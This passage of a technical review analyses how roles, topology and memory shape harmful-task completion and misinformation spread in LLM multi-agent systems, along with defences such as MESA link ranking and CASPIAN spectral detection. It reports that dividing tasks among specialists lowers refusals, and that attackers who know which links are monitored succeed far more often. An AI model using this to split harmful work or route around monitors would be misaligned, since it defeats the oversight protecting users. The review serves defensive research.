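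They varied roles, topology and memory separately. For roles, they kept a star topology with private memory and changed how the coordinator divides the work, from a single executor with all the tools to four specialists with different tools. For topology, they arranged four specialists as a star, chain or mesh. For memory, they let the agents see only their own notes, then also their own earlier reasoning, then everything that any agent had done. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of harmful tasks completed when one factor changes. All rows except the last are for GPT-4o.

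| What changes | BrowserART | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, in a star | 3.0–38.0 | 14.4–25.6 | 2.3–9.1 |
| Topology, four specialists | 7.0–31.0 | 17.5–42.5 | 9.1–15.9 |
| Memory, in a star | 31.0–33.0 | 17.5–23.8 | 9.1–13.6 |
| Memory, in a mesh | 7.0–11.0 | 15.0–20.6 | 13.6–18.2 |
| Model, in a star with four specialists | 1.0–37.0 | 0.0–17.5 | 4.5–9.1 |

A single GPT-4o agent completed 10.0%, 9.4% and 4.5% of the harmful tasks. The model row covers six models on BrowserART, two on RedCode-Gen and three on OS-Harm. On OS-Harm, a difference of four percentage points is only about two tasks.

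On BrowserART, splitting the tools between two specialists had the largest effect of any change in roles, raising completion to 38.0%. The system refused 75% of the requests at the planning stage when one agent did everything, but only 40% with two specialists. Hagag and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to what each agent sees, since a specialist told to click a button may have no way of knowing that the click is part of an attack.

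No topology was consistently safer. The star was the riskiest on BrowserART, at 31.0%, and the safest of the three on RedCode-Gen, at 17.5%. The chain was at 16.0% on BrowserART and 42.5% on RedCode-Gen. Perhaps its rate was higher on RedCode-Gen because a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification to the coding agent after passing through a design stage.

The topology comparison also changes more than the links. The star has a coordinator that the chain and the mesh lack, and its specialists see only their part of the task, while agents in the mesh see all of it. The problem is worse in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for tests of this kind. *ORBIT* credits "topology alone" with raising a Qwen model's rate from 17% to 36%, but it compares a single agent with a star, which also adds agents and divides the work.

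Conversely, roles can change while the graph stays the same. Hagag and colleagues tested two systems in which a planner hands its plan to one executor. The plan is a general goal in one system and a detailed list of steps in the other. On RedCode-Gen, the rate was 14.4% with the goal and 23.1% with the list.

### What a graph measure has to beat

Hagag and colleagues ran the same three topologies with six models on BrowserART, so their results can show the most that topology could explain. The figures are again percentages of harmful tasks completed.

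| | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 35 | 26 | 36 |

In an analysis of variance on these 18 numbers, the model accounts for 84% of the variation and the topology for 6%. The remaining 10% is noise and effects specific to one combination of model and topology, such as the mesh being safest for GPT-4o but not for Llama. A graph measure that gives each topology one score can therefore explain at most 6% of the variation in this table. The model's share would be smaller with a less varied set of models, since three of these six almost always refuse.

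But the 6% figure understates how useful such a measure could be to an operator who already knows which model the agents run on, because topology accounts for about a third of the variation that remains after subtracting each model's average. The type of task also limits how useful the measure is. For GPT-4o across the three task sets, topology explains 19% of the variation, the task set 30%, and the particular combination of the two 51%.

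A fair test would therefore start from a baseline without any graph measure and check whether adding one improves predictions for systems that the researchers left out of the fit:

baseline: harm predicted from model, roles, memory settings and task

test: the same, plus the graph measure

Without the baseline, a measure can look good because the riskier topology happened to contain the weaker model, or look useless because large differences between models hide a real effect. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) gives an extreme case. It ran 22 models on the same message structures, so the graph score didn't depend on the model, but the share of agents that adopted a norm ranged from about 0 with GLM-5 to about 1 with GPT-5.4.

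*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues the opposite, that neither the scale nor the alignment of the models decides the outcome. It reports that approval rates change when the same agents speak in a different order, and that this happens in three model families, including the larger models. But reordering the agents changes only which agent holds each position, not the shape of the graph, so the result supports recording each agent's role more than it supports measuring the graph's shape.

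Separating these factors requires a design like that of *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), which studies how confident groups of agents should be in their answers. It combines four models with five prompting styles to make 20 agents and uses the same 20 in every topology, so a difference between topologies can't come from a different mix of agents. The hub and leaf comparison in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* also separates the factors, by moving one attacker within a fixed network. NetSafe's ranking of five topologies doesn't separate them.

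## MESA: ranking the links whose corruption does most harm

An operator who wants to check messages between agents has to decide which links to check, and scores for agents help with that only indirectly. In the seven-agent example, C's centrality is the same whichever of its three links carries a false message. Lin, Yang and colleagues therefore classify multi-agent failures in *AgentAsk* by what goes wrong on a link. Their four types include data gaps and signal corruption. *MESA*, which a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison posted in June 2026 and later revised, tries to rank links before any attack by how much harm would follow if their content were wrong. In a customer-service workflow, its ranking does much better than random choice, but most of that advantage comes from trial runs of the workflow and little from the graph.

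### Shortest paths through a link

Edge betweenness applies betweenness centrality to links. The formula is the same as for agents, except that it covers every pair and σ(s,t|e) counts the shortest paths that use the link e:

B(e) = Σ σ(s,t|e) / σ(s,t)

In the seven-agent graph, CD separates A, B and C from the other four agents, so it carries the shortest paths of 3 · 4 = 12 of the 21 pairs. DE also carries 12. AC carries A's paths to everyone except B, so it scores 5, as do BC, EF and EG. AB and FG carry only the path between their ends, so they score 1. CD and DE are also bridges, links whose removal splits the graph. Adding a link between B and F leaves the graph with no bridges and lowers CD's score from 12 to 5. The new link has the highest score, 7.

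*Communicability Angles Reveal Critical Edges for Network Consensus Dynamics* (2015) calls edge betweenness the simplest index of which links are critical for a network to reach agreement, on the reasoning that the links with the most traffic should matter most. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, use it to place the first checks of their defence, ARGUS, because there are no messages yet to guide the choice. From the second round on, ARGUS also uses the content and number of messages on each link. The reported benefits are for the whole defence, so they don't show whether edge betweenness picked good links.

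### Eight features, one ranking

MESA uses six features of the graph. Three of them measure how far traffic concentrates on a link, and a high value counts as a risk: edge betweenness, whether the link is a bridge, and a score for how long the detour is if the link fails:

IB(e) = 1 − 1/(length of the shortest detour), or 1 if there is no detour

The other three are the degree of the link's better-connected end, the sender's out-degree and the receiver's in-degree. High values count as protective because well-connected agents have more chances to compare the messages they receive. In ValueFlow's formula, the receiver's in-degree similarly diluted the injected answer.

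The last two features come from running the workflow without an attack. For edge ablation, the researchers remove a link and measure how much accuracy drops. For message masking, they keep the link but replace its messages with plausible filler that contains no information. A link can matter by one measure and not the other, for instance if the workflow stalls without it but hardly uses the messages it carries.

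The researchers replace each feature's value with its rank among the links of the same network, scaled from 0 to 1, and reverse the ranks of the three protective features. The bridge indicator stays at 0 or 1. The final score is the unweighted average of the features. The table applies the six graph features to the seven-agent example, where each two-way link counts as two directed links with the same score.

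| | CD, DE | AB, FG | AC, BC, EF, EG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge betweenness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Detour score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bridge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Degrees of the two ends | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Average of the six ranks | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The bridges rank first, as they would by edge betweenness alone. But AB ranks above AC because A and B have fewer other contacts than C, even though AB carries one shortest path and AC carries five.

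The score doesn't use measured attack outcomes. An operator of a new system usually has no record of attacks on it, so a score that needed one would be available too late. Using the outcomes would also make the test circular, since the score would partly contain what it is supposed to predict. To separate the score from the test further, the revised version computes the features on one set of tasks and tests the ranking on another. Masking is still similar to the outcome being predicted, because it measures the effect of an empty message and the test measures the effect of a wrong one.

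### Predicted and measured harm

The test runs each workflow normally, reruns it with the content on one link made wrong, and compares the outcomes. A link's measured harm is the share of previously correct tasks that come out wrong in the rerun. The tests covered six designed networks of five or six agents (a hub with four workers, a chain, a hierarchy, a ring, a mesh and a hybrid) and two random networks of seven agents. They used five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 27 billion parameters.

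In the customer service tasks, agents with different roles decide 20 refund and warranty cases, and each sees only part of the information. In the software engineering tasks, agents with different roles solve 50 short Python problems, and all of them see the specification. In the debates, identical agents discuss 75 mathematics and commonsense questions.

In customer service, the most harmful fifth of the links accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. Some of that concentration is luck, because noisy scores put some links at the top by chance. With 20 cases, a single case moves a link's score by at least five points. Llama 3.1 8B got only 40% of the cases right in the hierarchy without an attack, so harm could be measured on only eight. The differences between links are not all noise, though. When the researchers rebuilt the customer-service workflow in LangGraph, the links' measured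 harm had a rank correlation with the original of 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for another.

The first version of the paper reports Spearman correlations between the predicted ranking and measured harm. Like Kendall's tau, these correlations depend only on order. They are averages over five models, or four for the debates.

| | Customer service | Software engineering | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six graph features | 0.35 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
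| All eight features | 0.39 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| Weights fitted afterwards to measured harm | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely between models. In customer service, the eight-feature score was 0.73 with Gemma 4 E4B but −0.22 with the larger Gemma 4 26B. In the debates, it ranged from −0.77 to 0.50. The last row is an upper limit because it uses the answers.

These correlations must pool links from several networks, because a correlation of 0.30, which the paper marks as significant, would need more than 40 links to be significant, and no single network has more than about 22. A score can do well in such a pool by distinguishing chains from meshes, since a bridge scores 1 in any network and sparse networks suffer more from attacks. The correlations suggest that the graph accounts for nearly all of the ranking's accuracy, but they may not show how well it ranks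 links within one network, which an operator needs to know when deciding which links to check first.

### A budget for a few links

The revised version tests this directly for customer service. The defender can protect 10% of the links in each network, and coverage is the share of all successful single-link attacks that target those links.

| Choice of links | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Random | 15.5% |
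| Six graph features | 16.9% |
| All eight features | 33.9% |
| Most harmful links, known in advance | 39.6% |

(Random choice covers more than 10% because the budget rounds up. In a chain with four links, the defender protects one, which is a quarter.)

The full score achieves most of the possible improvement over random choice, but the graph features alone beat random choice by only 1.4 points. Adding the two features from trial runs contributes another 17 points. In the first version, the graph features did better relative to chance, scoring 19% against 10%, but the full score reached 33%.

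The choice of networks explains much of this. In the ring and the mesh, all links are equivalent, so no graph feature can rank them. In the hub, every link carries the same number of shortest paths. Links to the hub have a sender with few contacts and a receiver with many, and links from the hub have the reverse, so the two degree features cancel out and all eight links tie. In the chain, only edge betweenness varies, and it is higher for the two middle links than for the two at the ends. Among the designed networks, only the hierarchy and the hybrid have links that differ much in their graph features. These features may do better in larger, less regular systems, but the two random networks, which are irregular, give little support for this. The average correlation with measured harm in those networks was 0.13 for the graph features and 0.19 for the full score, and the full score's correlation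 was distinguishable from zero for only one of the five models.

The full score also fails in software engineering, where it beats random choice by only 1.2 points at budgets of both 10% and 20%. Yet software engineering has the highest correlation of any task, 0.56, which is another reason not to treat the pooled correlations as a guide to a single network. The researchers say the score fails here because every agent sees the specification and can check a wrong message against it. The same probably applies to the debates, where attacks succeeded only about 7% of the time even in the worst network. The ranking seems to work when agents hold different information and some of it travels by only one route.

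Coverage assumes that a protected link is perfectly safe. The researchers also combined the ranking with a real detector, a language-inference model that looks for contradictions. They withheld the messages it flagged. The figures are for customer service, with two models and five networks.

| Links monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without attack | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked 20% | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
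| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| Top-ranked 40% | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| Random 40% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring the top-ranked fifth of the links prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring all of them, with less than a quarter of the detector calls. But this detector misses two thirds of the attacks wherever it is placed, and a better one might prevent more attacks if it also monitored the remaining links. The results cover only ten combinations of model and network, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 21.0% to 44.2% for the top-ranked fifth and 0.1% to 29.4% for a random fifth.

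Ranked placement also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, by 4.1 points compared with random placement, although the detector wrongly flagged about the same share of messages in both cases (14.1% and 14.8%). This is probably because a false alarm does more damage on a link the workflow depends on.

The ranking becomes less informative when several links are corrupted at once. In customer service, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the two top-ranked links were corrupted, 35% with two random links and 26% with the two lowest. With three links, the rates were 46%, 39% and 28%. With five, random links did slightly more damage than the top-ranked ones (50% against 47%), partly because two of the networks have no more than five links, so every choice includes them all. Corrupting more of the top-ranked links didn't increase the damage. Perhaps these links often lead to the same decision,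 so corrupting a second one adds little. If so, an operator can't find the best set of links to protect just by taking them from the top of the ranking.

A fixed choice of links to protect is also predictable. The researchers protected two links in small sparse networks against an attacker that could corrupt three, and assumed perfect protection. With a fixed choice, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time if the attacker didn't know which links were protected and 58.3% if it did. Protecting two random links gave success rates of 14.7% and 55.0%. The best compromise the researchers found was to draw the two at random from the four top-ranked links, which gave 12.8% and 47.8%.

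### Traffic, the final output and privileges

In software engineering, harm correlated positively with all three measures of concentration and negatively with all three measures of redundancy, as the researchers had expected. This fits the idea that bottleneck links are dangerous, but again the correlations appear to pool several networks. Edge betweenness also counts possible shortest paths rather than messages sent, and the researchers did not test whether links that carry more messages do more harm.

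One of MESA's eleven original candidate features scored each link by how close its receiver is to an agent that decides or acts. Adding this feature made the ranking 4.4 points worse, so the researchers dropped it. In networks this small, most links are only a step or two from the decision, so their scores differ little. By contrast, *Sherlock* (2025), which chooses which stages of a workflow to verify on a limited budget, always checks the final stages first, then the initial ones, then those with the most inputs.

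*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) recommends checking the start of the chain instead. Singh and Pawar put 346 wrong numbers into the output of the first agent in a four-agent chain that writes financial reports, and placed the same automatic check at each of the three handoffs. It caught 75.4% of the errors at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. A check after the last agent left 58.4% of the errors in the report, compared with 60.7% with no check. Edge betweenness would not reflect this decline, because the first and last links of a four-agent chain each carry three shortest paths and the middle link carries four.

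These numbers overstate the case for early checks. The check after the last agent could not correct anything, so it could hardly have lowered the number of surviving errors. The earlier checks had also removed most of the errors by the third handoff. Only 24.6% were still in the text, so the 10.7% that the third check caught was more than two fifths of what was left. Another of Singh and Pawar's experiments allows a fairer comparison, because it applied a similar check to every stage without correcting anything. That check recognised 91.9% of the errors in the first agent's output, 73.1% in the second's, 65.0% in the third's and 67.1% in the last. Errors become harder to find as agents turn figures into ratios and prose, but the check still recognised most of them at every stage.

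All of these errors started with the first agent, which also favours an early check. Suppose instead that each of the first three agents is equally likely to introduce an error, and that every error becomes harder to find at the same rate. A single check would then catch

first handoff: 0.919 / 3 = 31%

second handoff: (0.919 + 0.731) / 3 = 55%

third handoff: (0.919 + 0.731 + 0.650) / 3 = 77%

The best place for a single check is now the last handoff, because an earlier check would miss errors introduced after it. That choice depends on where errors start, which the graph doesn't record.

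The least evidence is about links that lead to agents with privileges. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, that the damage depends on both which agents an attacker can reach and what authority it can reach through them. MESA can't test this well because its agents have roles but no real tools. For example, a "transaction agent" has no access to a payment system and can only write text.

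The study does show that the sender's role matters. Corrupting links from internal agents such as the supervisor did the most harm, with attack success of about 70% in the ring, but an attacker would need inside access to do this. Attacks on links from the customer-facing agent and the database agent, which outsiders can influence more easily, succeeded around 5–18% of the time. The database agent's links were often the more harmful of the two, which the researchers attribute to other agents treating database reports as fact and being more sceptical of what customers say. When the researchers limited both attacks and protection to links that outsiders could influence, using the ranking to choose which links to protect lowered attack success from 16% to 10% in the hub and from 5% to 3% in the chain, and made no visible difference in the other four networks.

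## Spectral measures: when an error grows and when it dies out

Centrality measures compare agents and MESA compares links, while the spectral radius is a single number for a whole network. In simple models of spreading, it determines whether a small error reaches more and more agents or dies out, much as the reproduction number does for an infectious disease.

### Multiplying errors by the graph

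Suppose every agent passes its full amount of error to each neighbour in each step and keeps none. An agent's new amount is then the sum of its neighbours' old amounts. Multiplying the list of amounts by the adjacency matrix gives the same result. In a ring of six agents that each start with 0.01, the amounts double in every step, to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. In a complete graph of six, they grow fivefold in every step.

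In other graphs, the total grows less evenly. In a star, one unit at the hub becomes one unit at each of the five leaves, and the hub receives five units back in the next step. The total grows fivefold every two steps, or by an average factor of √5 ≈ 2.24 per step. In a chain, one unit at the end gives totals of 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 19, 33, 61 and 108 over the first nine steps, and the average growth settles at a factor of 1.80 per step.

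This long-run growth factor is the spectral radius, ρ. The same calculation gives each agent's eigenvector centrality, which measures how much a unit of error starting at that agent contributes to the long-run growth.

### The threshold

Real agents pass on an error only some of the time, and they sometimes correct it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this with two probabilities. In each round, an agent that holds a false claim passes it to a given neighbour with probability β, and drops the claim itself with probability δ. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

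s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π (1 − β · s_j(t))]

The product covers all neighbours j that send to i, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. While the claim is still rare, this chance is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities, and 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1. The whole list of probabilities then follows

s(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) · s(t) + β · A · s(t)

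where A is the adjacency matrix. In the long run A multiplies the list by ρ, so the error changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ per round. It grows if this factor is above 1, which means

β · ρ / δ > 1

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the error shrinks by 12% per round in a six-agent chain and grows by 20% in a complete graph. The table gives ρ for six agents and the value of β/δ above which an error grows.

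| | ρ | Threshold for β/δ |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.80 | 0.55 |
| Tree | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| Ring | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Wheel | 3.45 | 0.29 |
| Complete | 5.00 | 0.20 |

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents. They gave one agent a random codeword and, over five rounds, counted the agents whose output contained it. The fitted curves are close to the data, but each fit has two free parameters for only four points. The fitted β was 0.92 in a one-way chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a complete graph. If β described only how readily the agents copy each other, it should have been about the same in all three.

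The one-way chain also shows where the threshold fails. Nothing an agent sends comes back to it, so repeated multiplication eventually gives zero, and the spectral radius is 0. The codeword should have died out according to the threshold, but it reached 92% of the agents. It passed down the chain once, and the agents rarely dropped it. The spectral radius is 0 for any pipeline without feedback, however far an error travels.

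The threshold also predicts the outcome of short runs poorly. In a four-agent star, a filter that checked the claims in each message lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of affected agents from 80% to 4%. The fitted δ was 0 with the filter, so the system was still above the threshold, but the error grew too slowly to spread much before the run ended.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. Xie and colleagues planted errors in two frameworks with a star topology. An error planted at the hub reached every agent, while an error planted at a worker had an infection rate of 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. The spectral radius is the same wherever the error starts.

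### Enough votes, but not too many links

A network can have too few links to be safe. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) adds the requirement that each agent have enough neighbours to check its answer against.

The model follows one false claim. An agent is susceptible if it has neither the claim nor a correction, exposed once it has received the claim, infectious while it asserts the claim or passes it on, and corrected once it has rejected the claim. An exposed agent can reject the claim before repeating it, and a susceptible agent can become corrected by checking the facts before it receives the claim. Corrected agents can lose the correction, for example when it drops out of their context, and become susceptible again.

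If all agents behave alike, the early growth of the claim depends on

R = q · τ · ρ

Here τ is the average number of times an infectious agent exposes each neighbour before it is corrected. The susceptibility q is the share of agents without a correction, multiplied by the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim. If three quarters of agents have no correction and two thirds of those adopt the claim when exposed, q is 0.5. If τ is also 0.5, then with six agents R is 0.45 in a chain, 0.86 in a wheel and 1.25 in a complete graph, so the claim spreads only in the complete graph.

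For reliability, Niu and colleagues assume that each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and that every answer is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 0.8, a vote of three answers is right 89.6% of the time and a vote of five 94.2%. A sixth answer doesn't improve the vote, because it only creates ties. In a group of six, going from four neighbours each to a complete graph therefore raises R by a quarter without making the vote more reliable.

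The two requirements can conflict because the spectral radius is never smaller than the mean degree, which in turn is never smaller than the lowest degree. If every agent needs at least k neighbours, then

R ≥ q · τ · k

R reaches this minimum when every agent has exactly k neighbours. Hubs raise R. A six-agent star and a six-agent chain both have five links, but the star has the larger spectral radius, even though each of its leaves has only one neighbour.

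In an example from Niu and colleagues, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and each needs at least 16 neighbours to reach the target of 90%. With τ = 0.12, whether a suitable network exists depends on q. If q is 1/6, R stays below 1 even in a complete graph. If q is 1/3, each agent can have between 16 and 24 neighbours. If q is 2/3, R is already 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no network meets both requirements.

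These numbers depend heavily on the independence assumption. Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes help less, and no degree may be high enough to reach the target.

### When each sender has a fixed output

So far, every added link has carried as much as the existing ones. This is realistic for a group chat, where every member receives the full message. But if an agent can send only a fixed number of messages, having more neighbours means sending fewer messages to each. Niu and colleagues model this by dividing a sender's total exposure b equally among its links.

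Multiplying by the matrix then moves the error around without changing its total. In a star, the hub passes a fifth of its error to each leaf, and each leaf passes all of its error to the hub. The spectral radius of the divided matrix is 1 for every network in which each agent sends to someone, so

R = q · b

and the number of links no longer matters. The same happens if the receivers divide a fixed amount of attention among their sources, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Whether dense networks spread errors more easily therefore depends on a fact that the unweighted graph omits, namely whether an extra link adds communication or only divides it.

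In simulations with 32 agents, cascades became gradually more common as R rose past the threshold of 1. Niu and colleagues counted a cascade when at least seven agents asserted the claim. With a fixed exposure per link and q = 1/3, the share of runs with a cascade rose from 4.6% at 16 neighbours (R = 0.64) to 19.6% at 30 (R = 1.20). With a fixed output per sender, R was 1.20 for every number of neighbours, but the share still varied between 15.8% and 28.2%. In a group this small, an error can die out by chance even when R is above 1.

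### An experiment with a built-in result

Niu and colleagues then ran an experiment with six instances of xAI's grok-4.3 on invented questions with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90. One agent spread a false answer in a report with a stated reliability of 0.80. The researchers ran the same 36 tasks on a ring, on a network where each agent had four neighbours, and on a complete graph. They followed 12 of the tasks until the false answer stopped spreading, and ended the other 24 after the first step.

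| Neighbours per agent | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that adopted the error at once (36 tasks) | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.667 |
| Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it (12 tasks) | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The model chose the source with the higher stated reliability in all 420 decisions and answered "unsure" when the two were equal. Only the agents at 0.74 and 0.78, two of the six, could therefore adopt the error. Since the researchers rotated the reliabilities evenly around the network, a third of the exposed neighbours had to adopt it, and the values in the first row are a third of 2, 4 and 5. The last row couldn't exceed 0.333 because by then every agent that could adopt the error had done so.

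Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a test of instruction-following rather than an estimate of how errors spread spontaneously. The test confirms that more links expose more agents when each link carries a full message. It can't show whether honest neighbours help an agent resist, because each agent decided only once, when the error first reached it, and didn't see the other agents' correct answers.

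### Why the complete graph breaks the order

NetSafe's agents did see each other's answers, both the wrong and the right ones. The table compares the spectral radius with NetSafe's final accuracies, in percent. The last column shows a calculation explained below.

| | ρ | Fact | CSQA | One majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.80 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| Tree | 1.90 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
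| Ring | 2.00 | 78.2 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Wheel | 3.45 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| Complete | 5.00 | 80.4 | 58.3 | 59.7 |

Among the first four networks, accuracy falls as the spectral radius rises, except that the ring does better than the tree. The complete graph has by far the largest radius, so it would be expected to come last, but it comes second on Fact. The radius puts the five networks in the same order as network efficiency does, so it predicts their accuracy ranking no better.

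A likely reason is that the spreading models leave out the effect of honest messages. In the update rule above, an agent with one misinformed neighbour adopts the error with probability β, whether its other neighbours are silent or four of them object. The correction rate δ is also the same whether an agent has one honest neighbour or four.

A simple vote shows how much the honest neighbours could matter. Suppose each normal agent is right with probability p, the attacker is always wrong, and every normal agent takes one majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, with a coin toss for ties. In the wheel, with the attacker at the hub, each agent counts three honest votes and one wrong one. In the complete graph, it counts five honest votes and one wrong one. NetSafe's agents averaged about 65% on CSQA without an attacker, and p = 0.65 gives

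wheel: p³ + ½ · 3p²(1 − p) = 0.496

complete: p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + ½ · 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.597

The same calculation for the other networks gives the last column of the table. It puts all five in the right order on CSQA and comes within four points of each measured accuracy.

This calculation was made after the fact for five networks and leaves out nine of the ten rounds. It also does worse on the other question sets. On Fact, with p = 0.93, its ranking swaps only the chain and the complete graph, but it predicts accuracies of 90–98%, while the actual ones were 67–84%. On GSMath, it ranks the wheel last instead of second. Still, it shows that honest votes alone could make up for errors spreading more easily in the complete graph.

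Both effects appear in Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. In their experiments, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was highest with a moderate number of links. Very sparse networks didn't spread useful insights well enough, and very dense ones spread too many errors. Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, but this requires knowing which agents are accurate.

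The balance also depends on the model. The mesh has a larger spectral radius than the star, and in the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues it was safer than the star with some models but not with others. No measure of the graph alone can predict both results.

### Successor representations

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tried to predict three kinds of failure from the graph before running any agents. They scale the adjacency matrix so that each row adds up to 1, call the result P, and add up its effects over all numbers of steps, giving each further step 90% of the weight of the one before:

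M = I + 0.9P + 0.9²P² + … = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹

M is the successor representation, a tool from reinforcement learning. The researchers computed three numbers from it. They expected its spectral radius to predict accumulated error, and its spectral gap (the difference between the two largest eigenvalues in absolute value) to predict how fast agents agree. They expected its condition number (the ratio of the most to the least that M can stretch a vector) to predict sensitivity to a changed input.

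The experiment tested the predictions on one task, in which Qwen2.5-7B agents updated a number and two other values by fixed rules over 12 steps. The chain used one agent per step. The star used four agents and a judge, and the mesh used four agents that saw each other's proposals, revised their own and then voted. Each topology had 100 runs.

| | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius of M | 1 | 10 | 10 |
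| Accumulated error | 2,094 | 1,184 | 1,241 |
| Condition number | 9.95 | 28.61 | 13.00 |
| Change in final value after a changed input | 238 | 444 | 247 |

The spectral radius mispredicted the error, since the chain has the smallest radius but the largest error. Parks and Alharthi report a rank correlation of −1.0 between radius and error, but the star and the mesh have the same radius, so the correlation is −0.87. The spectral gap correctly ranked the chain last for agreement but ranked the star and the mesh in the wrong order.

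The condition number ranked all three topologies correctly, but a random ranking would do so one time in six. The correct order is itself uncertain, because the chain and the mesh differ in sensitivity by about 10, with a standard error of about 28. Only the star clearly differs from the other two.

Part of the problem is how the researchers drew the graphs. They drew the chain as 12 agents in a row, one per step, but drew the star and the mesh each as a single group with two-way links that stands for all 12 steps. If they had drawn each step of the star separately, its graph would also have had no feedback and a radius of 1.

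Parks and Alharthi have a better explanation for the error that doesn't need the spectral radius. If each agent makes an independent random error, averaging k agents per step divides the typical error by √k. With four agents, this predicts twice the error in the chain as in the other topologies. The chain's error was actually 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's. Extra links have the same benefit in the voting example. But the chain used one model call per step, the star five and the mesh eight, so we can't attribute the improvement to the links alone.

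They also propose a corrected measure, which multiplies the spectral radius by an averaging factor of about one half for the star and the mesh. They claim this restores the right order, but the values in their table give 1 for the chain and about 5 for the star and the mesh, so the chain still has the lowest predicted error. The study's outcomes are arithmetic errors, so it provides no direct evidence about attacks or other harm.

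### Following the spectrum during a run

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) uses spectral measures to detect an attack while it spreads, rather than to choose a topology beforehand. After every turn, it estimates how much each agent influences every other agent. An influence score is high if one agent's activity improves predictions of another's behaviour over those made from the second agent's history alone. *CASPIAN* estimates influence separately for messages, shared memory, tools and execution data such as delays and errors, then combines the results into one matrix.

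The warning is based on the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure how strongly it can stretch a list of numbers in different directions. Unlike the spectral radius, singular values reflect one-way influence. For example, a one-way chain with links of strength 1 has a spectral radius of 0 but a largest singular value of 1. A warning starts when λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ both rise and λ₂ grows relative to λ₁. This pattern is meant to show that influence has begun to flow strongly along several connected routes.

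Further conditions must confirm the warning, either immediately or over the following turns. One of them, a test for a sudden "phase shift", is redundant as published because it requires the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ to exceed the absolute change, which always happens when a ratio below 1 rises.

After confirming an attack, *CASPIAN* labels three agents:

origin: the most outgoing influence when the warning starts

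amplifier: the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence

bridge: the highest product of outgoing and incoming influence

A "bridge" in this sense does not have to be a bottleneck. If every link in the seven-agent example has an influence of 1 in each direction, C and E each score 3 · 3 = 9 and D scores 2 · 2 = 4. *CASPIAN* would choose C or E as the bridge, although D has the highest betweenness and is the only connection between the teams.

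Venkatesh and colleagues tested detection on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones from two benchmarks, TAMAS and ACIArena, running each in four agent frameworks. In AutoGen, *CASPIAN* detected 86.8% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 71.3% for a language model that read the full log afterwards and 64.5% for the best of three other graph-based detectors. In a second framework, LLM Debate, *CASPIAN*'s detection rate is 84.2% in the comparison with other detectors but 71.8% to 76.1% in the detailed results, so its lead there may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

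Across all frameworks, *CASPIAN*'s detection rate fell from 79.0% to 61.2% when it used only the communication channel, the part of the data that a message graph records.

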